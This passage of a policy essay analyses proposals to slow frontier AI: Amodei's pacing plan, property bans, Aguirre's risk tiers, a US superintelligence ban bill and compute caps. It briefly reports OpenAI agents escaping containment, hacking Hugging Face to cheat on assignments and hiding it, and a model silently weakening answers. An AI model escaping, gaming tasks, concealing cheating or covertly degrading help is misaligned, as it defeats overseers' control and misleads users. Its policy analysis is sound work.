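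He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for one, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful and doubt that five years would be enough.

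His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
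3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

In the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These measures are consistent with slowing down, because slowing down uses up a lead that they are supposed to extend. Anthropic had argued in *2028* that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

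Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both expressed support, even though their companies compete with Anthropic and competitors have the most to gain if Anthropic alone slows down. Their support did not commit either of them to anything.

The Chinese commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry was treating a company executive's blog post as if it were American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the best point against Amodei. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict chips, computing power and models in order to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese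 open-source models. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, similarly argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry.

Other critics complained that the plan would favor China. They and the commerce ministry can't both be right about its effect. The American lead would grow only if the chip controls delayed China more than the slowdown delayed the United States, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either delay.

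The ministry's answer shows that China is unlikely to accept restraint as part of a plan to keep it permanently behind. Amodei didn't propose a halt on equal terms, so the answer doesn't show how China would respond to one. He ruled out a halt more plainly in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He was raising the same objection about rivals, even though he had just argued for slowing down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

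*Part 2* proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a requirement to pace the frontier. Amodei praised the new incident channel with China and said that a White House accord on AI had advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

### How much one company's pause achieves

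Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues.

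In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and Plan A, modelled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 8 to 12 hours for each week that Anthropic waits.

The figure comes from a model and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but only a much larger error would change the conclusion. A company gains very little time by delaying a training run while its competitors and most of its own research carry on, so the claim that restraint is useless is nearly right in this case.

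A delay by every leading developer would be different, since no competitor would carry on in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that someone else would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and in a couple of years if China paused too, which suggests how much the number of participants matters. These figures measure something slightly different from the AI Futures Project's, because they assume that the countries stop completely and don't resume after six weeks. Still, the delay seems to grow from days to months when a whole country pauses instead of one company.

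OpenAI has paused training too, for the narrower purpose of repairing its own security, and it started again without waiting for anyone else to do the same. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

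These pauses are better evidence than speeches because the companies gave up time in a close contest. They show that developers sometimes hold back. But each company chose how long to wait and what to exempt, and neither pause depended on what a rival did. A Chinese official would therefore learn little from them about whether the United States would keep a promise to stop.

Neither country has yet bound itself to slow down. American bills to ban or restrict superintelligence have not become law, China is still preparing its legislation, and the summit announcements don't include penalties for either side. The United States has binding rules on the export of advanced chips, but they are meant to slow China.

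## Can dangerous properties be banned instead of levels of capability?

Before two governments can agree to restrain AI, they have to define what the agreement forbids. Some proposals forbid particular properties, meaning what a system does or what its developers built it to do, rather than all AI above some level of ability, because ability is a poor guide to danger. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biochemist doesn't threaten human control, while a program with fairly low ability can do a lot of damage if it copies itself from computer to computer.

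Banning dangerous properties gives countries less reason to cheat, because they give up less when most useful AI stays legal. The ban also still applies if someone finds a way to build the forbidden system with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which was worth around two years of progress. They also worry that methods other than deep learning might need far less computing power. A limit on compute could miss a self-copying system built that way, but a ban on AI that copies itself would still cover it. Their own remedy is to restrict research into methods that need less computation, and they hope to do this with negligible damage outside AI, even if the restriction has to be somewhat broad within it.

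### The prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*

Phase 0, the first phase of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, would ban superintelligence and three properties that could lead to it or make it impossible to contain.

ControlAI defines superintelligence roughly as most people do, as AI that significantly surpasses humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Banning it means banning a level of capability, which is hard to enforce by testing because a test that proves a system superintelligent comes too late. Regulators would have to look for signs of intent instead, such as research plans or promises to investors. This is easier because several companies say openly what they are trying to build. Specialised systems would stay legal however capable they were, as would general systems well below the human level if they complied with the other bans.

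The ban on AI that improves AI is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. ControlAI limits it to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. A neural network is a found system, since training is a search for weights that work. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, is not, so engineers could still use ordinary software to build AI. They could also use AI for unrelated work, such as designing drugs or checking contracts. Evidence of a breach would be in a laboratory's own records, which show who or what wrote the training code, chose the experiments and produced the data. ControlAI says the definition limits the burden of the ban because it leaves most software alone. But nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system, so the definition gives ordinary AI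 research much less protection.

ControlAI would also prohibit systems capable of breaking out of their environment, for example by getting into computers their operators never authorised them to use. Some breaches are obvious. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the incident that alarmed Amodei, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide the cheating, while acknowledging to one another that it went against what their supervisors had asked.

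Regulators would much rather discover that an AI can break out through a test on a sealed network than through an attack on a real company. Breaking out takes the same skills as finding security flaws, which defenders badly want AI to do. The ban would still allow a scanner that reports flaws to a person and cannot run an attack. It would probably rule out a general agent that is good at security work, even if the agent had never misbehaved, because the ban is on being able to escape.

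The last of the four bans is on "unbounded" systems, meaning those whose abilities the developer cannot establish in advance. The burden of proof is on the developer, who may not deploy a system without a sound argument that it lacks a given dangerous ability. Either the lack of such an argument or the later discovery of an ability the developer had ruled out would show a breach. The argument is short for many programs, such as a chess engine, which can only output chess moves, or an image classifier, which can only pick labels from a list. Nobody has a comparable argument for a large language model, which can output any text, including working computer code. Read strictly, this ban would take most general-purpose models off the market.

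*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), written for a hackathon that ControlAI took part in, challenges six of the plan's policies one by one. It finds some definitions vague and the rules on capabilities technically unsound, and argues that states would need more incentives to sign. A hackathon entry doesn't carry much weight, but the complaint about vagueness is fair. "A broad range of tasks" can be read in many ways, and a company facing closure would dispute the wording.

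### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre calls the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence the triple intersection. His scheme regulates a system according to how many of the three it has in a strong form:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do this.
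- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.

The number of strong properties determines the risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3. RT-4 is for systems that exceed his compute caps.

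| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use, and may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, plus controllability and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
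| RT-4 | Above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is below a set level. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, says a guarantee would have to state how likely something is to happen and give a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other dangerous industries already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. The most ambitious guarantee the chapter describes would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut a system down. Programmers can now prove simple properties of fairly short programs. AI that helps with proofs might extend this to much larger programs, and perhaps to AI itself.

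Aguirre also wants to change who pays for harm. In the United States, people harmed by a product often have to show that someone was at fault. He would treat building and running a system with all three properties as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be crimes.

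Developers could escape strict liability through safe harbours, which return them to the ordinary rules. These would cover weak systems, which perform worse than human experts at their intended tasks; narrow systems, which do only a fixed, limited set of things; and passive systems, which can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes. Systems that use much less compute than permitted, or whose developers can guarantee that they are safe and controllable, would also qualify. To claim most of these exemptions, a developer would submit a safety case to a regulator or an accredited auditor.

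This scheme improves on a flat ban by letting a company choose which property to give up. A hospital might want a very capable general adviser that never acts by itself, while a warehouse might want robots that act by themselves without medical knowledge. But liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A firm worth a trillion dollars has no more to lose from a ten-trillion-dollar disaster than from a one-trillion-dollar disaster, and nobody will sue if AI has taken over the courts. Strict liability can therefore only supplement the licences and caps.

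### Three systems in the tiers

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. It is as good as an expert at one kind of task and does nothing until somebody gives it a protein. It has one strong property and belongs in RT-1. Its developer could claim the safe harbour for narrow systems or the one for passive systems.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, is harder to classify. As a chatbot, it is general and matches experts on many problems, which suggests RT-2. But a programmer can put the same model in a loop that lets it run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next. Since a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous, a strict regulator might put o3 in RT-3 before anyone had built that loop.

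An agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or one of its successors already acts in a loop and can work through a long programming job without supervision, so it is autonomous. It is also general, because the same model can draft a contract or solve a problem in mathematics. Only its intelligence is open to dispute, since a system can be an expert programmer without being an expert at most other things. That argument gets weaker with each release, so it would be difficult for a regulator to keep such an agent out of RT-3 for long.

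In March 2025 Aguirre could still describe AI systems as capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. RT-3 was then a category for the near future, but it now arguably describes products that companies sell. A model that already exists can't be approved before training, and no developer can guarantee that a very large neural network is controllable. As written, the scheme would force companies to withdraw their best agents or weaken one of the agents' three properties.

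Autonomy is the easiest property to weaken, by making a person approve every important step. But customers would lose much of what they are paying for, and anyone who had the model's weights could remove the restriction.

The problem of rivals is worse when a ban covers agents that countries already use. A rule against building something leaves both sides where they are. But if countries have to give up existing agents, a government could secretly keep its own by copying some files before the inspectors arrive. It would then have an advantage from the first day without building anything new.

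A regulator could soften the scheme by letting today's agents operate under supervision and forbidding only "full" AGI. Aguirre reserves that term for systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans, which is a higher standard than matching an ordinary expert. The softer version would be much easier to pass, but someone would have to measure how capable each agent was, and the tiers were supposed to make that measurement less important.

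### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Politicians have started to turn these ideas into legislation. In early September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the American bill on 23 September 2026.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The word "match" extends the ban to AGI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial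 superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill more narrowly, as banning a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

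The part of the bill closest to *A Narrow Path* is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including inside the company that made it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the six include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, get around restrictions in order to hack into computers, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

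Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Reason is a libertarian magazine and can be expected to dislike a new federal department, but it is right that the bill would make current models illegal if the sponsors have described them correctly.

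Some of the listed traits are also found in systems far less advanced than frontier AI. A program that plays poker well deceives humans, because bluffing is part of the game. Many agents write small tools for themselves as they work, which arguably modifies their own functions. A court might read the list more sensibly, but developers would have to plan for the possibility that it wouldn't. Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known, serious risk, and anyone who trains a large model knows that it might turn out to be deceptive.

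Sanders and Casar could reply that outlawing today's most advanced systems is close to the bill's purpose, since they want development to pause and think the industry is already losing control. That position is consistent, but it differs from banning a few dangerous properties while allowing useful AI to continue. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. But a general model that helps medical researchers may well be banned under the bill's list of traits, because much of what makes it useful in biology could also help someone design a biological weapon.

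Cappelletti reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill partly addresses this objection by making it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Roll Call reported that the new department would have to work with the State Department on this. But the American ban would not depend on any agreement from China.

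### When does AI-assisted research become self-improvement?

In November Casar began to argue for a smaller measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. According to Reason, he then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

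A narrow bill would not cover poker programs, but it would depend entirely on a term that the wider bill uses once and never defines. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the wider bill.

"AI improving AI" is hard to define because developers have used AI to build AI for years. They often train a chatbot with a second network that scores its answers. They also use the output of large models to teach smaller ones, and classifiers to remove low-quality training data. In each case one found system improves another, so *A Narrow Path* would seem to forbid them all. Engineers also use AI to write and correct the code that trains the next model. A ban on all of this would be fairly clear, but it would outlaw the normal working methods of every leading laboratory.

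Lawmakers could allow AI to help as long as people stay involved. The trouble is that a little human involvement doesn't slow things down much. Suppose people do a share *h* of the work on each new model, AI does the rest, and the AI's part takes almost no time. Research then goes 1/*h* times as fast as it did when people did everything:

| Share of the work that people still do | Speed of research |
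|---|---|
| All of it | 1 |
| Half | 2 times as fast |
| One tenth | 10 times as fast |
| One hundredth | 100 times as fast |

People are involved in every row of the table. The real speed-up would be smaller than the table suggests, because however quickly AI designs experiments, they still need time to run on chips. But the table shows no natural place to draw a legal line between assisted and automated research. A company could also keep a human in the process only to click "approve".

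A third approach is to regulate the speed of progress, as Amodei suggests with his speed limits. This targets what people fear, but speed is hard to measure, and a laboratory may also progress faster because it has doubled its chips or hired better researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* relied on data from inside the company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could have helped others to accelerate. If a cooperative American company won't publish that evidence, it is hard to imagine a Chinese one giving it to American inspectors, or the reverse.

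When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it announced that the model would give customers less effective help with some AI development, partly because of concerns about recursive self-improvement. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If the estimate was right, a company can separate the most worrying requests from the vast majority of ordinary programming. But the model would have weakened its answers without telling the user, even on subjects such as the design of AI chips. Willison and many others disliked this, and Anthropic backed down. The restriction also applied to outside customers, while the self-improvement that Casar wants to ban would happen mainly inside the laboratories.

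The extreme case is the easiest to define. In it, AI runs the whole cycle of research and training, and people make no important decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "intelligence recursion" and treat it as a possible reason for sabotage. A narrow bill could forbid it and make companies report how much of their research AI does. Such a bill would be worth having, but a laboratory where people still did a tenth of the work would remain legal, and it might already be moving too fast for anyone to supervise.

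### What a rival gains by cheating

A property ban answers the objection about rivals better if Aguirre is right that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. In *Engineering the future* he points out that physicists don't need an artificial physicist to do better nuclear physics, since they can do it themselves with better tools. He concedes one drawback, that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. But people can still have any benefits that only AGI offers later, once somebody knows how to build it safely.

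In the invented game, a country that builds alone and wins gains *W* over what it would have had if both sides had held back. Suppose a ban on all advanced AI makes *W* equal to 20, because a country that cheats gets both military power and a great deal of ordinary wealth that everyone else has given up. Cheating is then worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 20/110, or about 18 per cent. If a narrower ban lets both countries keep the wealth, *W* falls to 10 and the limit to 10 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 15 per cent would break the broad ban but keep to the narrow one.

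However, governments most fear that a rival will use autonomous AI to dominate them. AI tools for medicine and industry make a country richer, but they don't reduce the advantage of a rival that can defeat its army. Banning dangerous properties therefore weakens the economic reason to cheat much more than the military one.

Banning dangerous properties instead of levels of capability also makes cheating quicker. A country could legally keep powerful general models, skilled engineers and large data centres, which are most of what it needs to build a forbidden agent. Some models would need only a loop that keeps prompting them to take the next step. A stricter ban would leave a cheat with more to rebuild and give other countries more time to notice. Negotiators have to weigh that extra time against the greater temptation to break a stricter treaty.

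The main weakness of property bans is that nobody can see a property from outside. The same chips can run a tool or an agent, and the building looks the same either way. To tell the difference, inspectors need access to the model and the records of how people use it. Even then, a test can prove that a system has an ability but can't easily prove that it lacks one, because a better test might have found it. Inspectors also see only the models that the country chooses to show them.

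Governments have better ways to find out whether an AI system built at home has a banned property. Courts can demand internal documents, auditors can examine a company's models, and employees can report what they have seen. Strict liability also gives victims and their lawyers a reason to look for evidence. None of this works against a rival's military laboratory, which no American or Chinese victim could usefully sue. A foreign government is much more likely to find the laboratory's chips than to learn what runs on them.

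## Would a hard limit on computing power work?

Aguirre and MIRI both want a hard limit on computing power because it is easier to find a rival's chips than to determine the properties of its AI. Chips are physical and scarce, and anyone who knows a chip's speed and running time can estimate how many operations it performed.

A limit on compute applies before a dangerous system exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by its abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. A developer does know roughly how many operations a training run will take, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance. Aguirre thinks stopping a system before it is built matters because a company that has paid for a powerful system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and because somebody may leak or steal it.

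Arms-control treaties often set numerical limits because people argue less about numbers than about words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons.

But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and Aguirre himself calls it "very imperfect". *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which was given more initial training data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

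### Two sets of limits

Aguirre would first require developers to report the compute behind every model above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^18 FLOP/s in use (about a thousand H100s). At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry a cryptographically signed record of the compute that went into it. Aguirre would then forbid any output that depends on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, nearly all of which is normally used in training, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s).

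His example of how to begin partly answers the objection about rivals. The US government would ask companies, including foreign ones that do business in America or use American-made chips, to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. An international agency would later take over the limits and could raise or lower them.

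Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Above that, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only methods on an approved list. New training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, except for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

For models that already exist when the treaty begins, the limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the downloaded weights, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to them.

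The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s or the equivalent, fits these numbers. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of this. Sixteen of them then manage

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. On either estimate, the owner of a small cluster could do enough training to need approval within weeks, but would take years to reach the forbidden level.

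Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the largest data centre it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could pass the treaty's absolute limit in less than half an hour.

| Total compute | Rule | 16 H100s take | Colossus 2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 18 days | 17 seconds |
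| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 6 months | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training (Scher and colleagues) | 5 years | 28 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | Reporting (Aguirre) | 50 years | 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban (Aguirre) | 5,000 years | 19 days |

So a cap barely slows a government that owns such a data centre and openly breaks the rules. It makes the breach clear, but that only helps if other countries are already watching the building and are ready to act.

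### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

Aguirre wants his cap to stop only a runaway to superintelligence. He admits that a cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and he leaves AGI mainly to liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They don't know at what scale the danger starts, and they think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also want a margin of safety in case algorithms improve. Because their draft sets no numerical limit on inference, it has to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place.

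Nobody had trained a system with 10^27 FLOP by March 2025, so Aguirre's cap would not have ruled out any existing system. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP was already below what some developers were using when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues point out that countries have accepted limits below their existing strength before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

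The largest training runs have probably reached Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. But developers often don't publish enough to estimate their compute, and Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, somebody would have passed the cap about five months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a LessWrong post, puts one 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and guesses that it is "probably Mythos 5". This is only one forum author's estimate, but it agrees with the trend.

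If it's right, Aguirre's cap now has the same problem as a ban on today's agents, because a dishonest country could secretly keep what it already has. He calls the number adjustable, so negotiators could raise it to 10^28, but the cap won't limit the industry if they raise it every time the industry reaches it.

The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP covers far more models. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25. Many useful tools need far less computation. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. That is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount that would need approval under the treaty. Even a very strict cap could therefore still allow narrow scientific tools.

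### What counts towards the total

A developer can understate the computing power used for a model by counting only the last stage of training. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, including those used to prepare the data, train the model and run it. If some of the data came from another AI, he would also count that AI's training, and keep tracing back until he reached a point where a person had made a significant change.

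This matters most for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP to train a teacher and another 3 × 10^25 to train a student. The student's own training is far below the cap, but Aguirre's rule adds the teacher's compute, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^27 and makes the student illegal.

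The rule works less well across borders. If a Chinese company trains a student on answers bought from an American service, it probably doesn't know how much compute training the teacher took, and it doesn't want to report that figure. The web is also full of text written by AI, and nobody can trace it all. Scher and colleagues don't add the teacher's compute to the student's in their definitions, and rely more on their list of approved methods.

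Aguirre's rule also covers swarms of agents. If agents send each other messages, their compute counts together because each one's work affects the others' output. If a million customers have separate conversations with the same model, the compute for those conversations isn't combined.

However, he doesn't count trial models that developers train and then discard, which could become a big loophole. According to a September 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. The company's projected spending on compute for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer could obey a cap of 10^27 FLOP per model and still use many times that to find better ways to train. Scher and colleagues partly close this loophole by counting large searches for the best settings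 as part of a training run.

### How long a cap lasts

Compute caps wear out, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose that some dangerous ability would take *C* FLOP to train with today's methods, and that governments set the cap *R* times lower, at *C*/*R*. If better methods divide the requirement by *a* every year, it is down to *C*/*a*^*t* after *t* years. The cap fails when the two are equal, so it lasts

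*T* = ln *R* / ln *a* years.

With *R* = 1,000 this is 6.3 years if *a* is 3, and 3 years if *a* is 10.

| Yearly reduction, *a* | Years if *R* = 10 | Years if *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

*R* is unknown because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If today's methods could produce it with less compute than the cap allows, the cap is useless from the first day. Even without *R*, we can use the formula to compare the two proposals. The cap that is a thousand times lower lasts 6.3 years longer if *a* is 3, but only 3 years longer if *a* is 10.

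A fixed cap can't provide the twenty-year halt that ControlAI wants. If the computing power required keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year (*a* = 3), the cap would have to be about 3.5 billion times below today's requirement. With a more realistic cap, a thousand times below today's requirement, *a* would have to fall to about 1.4. A long halt therefore also requires slowing down research or continuing to lower the cap.

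### How fast the requirement is falling

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a figure they take from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates were once close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares a halving time of eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year, with Amodei's guess of fourfold and a third figure of about threefold.

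More recent estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was around 10 a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The data are poor because companies keep their training compute secret and models soon score near the maximum on the tests.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft treaty, undermines the treaty's assumption about how quickly algorithms improve. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The estimates range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 a year, depending on how the results are combined. The forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20 a year, a thousandfold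 margin lasts 2.3 years, compared with 6.3 years under the treaty's assumption.

The faster figure may be too pessimistic for a cap on superintelligence, because it measures how little computing power developers need to match an ability that others have already reached. Later developers can copy known methods and learn from the output of stronger models, but they can't distil a superintelligence that nobody has built. The faster figure is still the right one for a rival trying to catch up with the best existing models.

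Other estimates are lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the figure at only about 1.6 a year with the amount of data and model size held constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examined the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models to measure how much each had helped. At that scale they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other innovations from the literature.

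Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

This finding is the most favorable to a cap. If efficiency improved partly because training runs kept growing, a cap that stops them growing will also slow the improvement. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is a factor of only about 1.5 a year, and at that rate efficiency gains would take more than 16 years to use up a thousandfold margin. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the treaty would allow runs a million times larger. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and a cap on compute doesn't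 stop anyone from improving their data.

### Why falling prices are a different matter

The value of *a* should not include the falling price of using AI, because the cap limits operations, not dollars. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price was falling thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year at a fixed level of performance. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete, and neither reduces the number of operations needed to train a model. Setting *a* = 13 in the formula would wrongly give 2.7 years.

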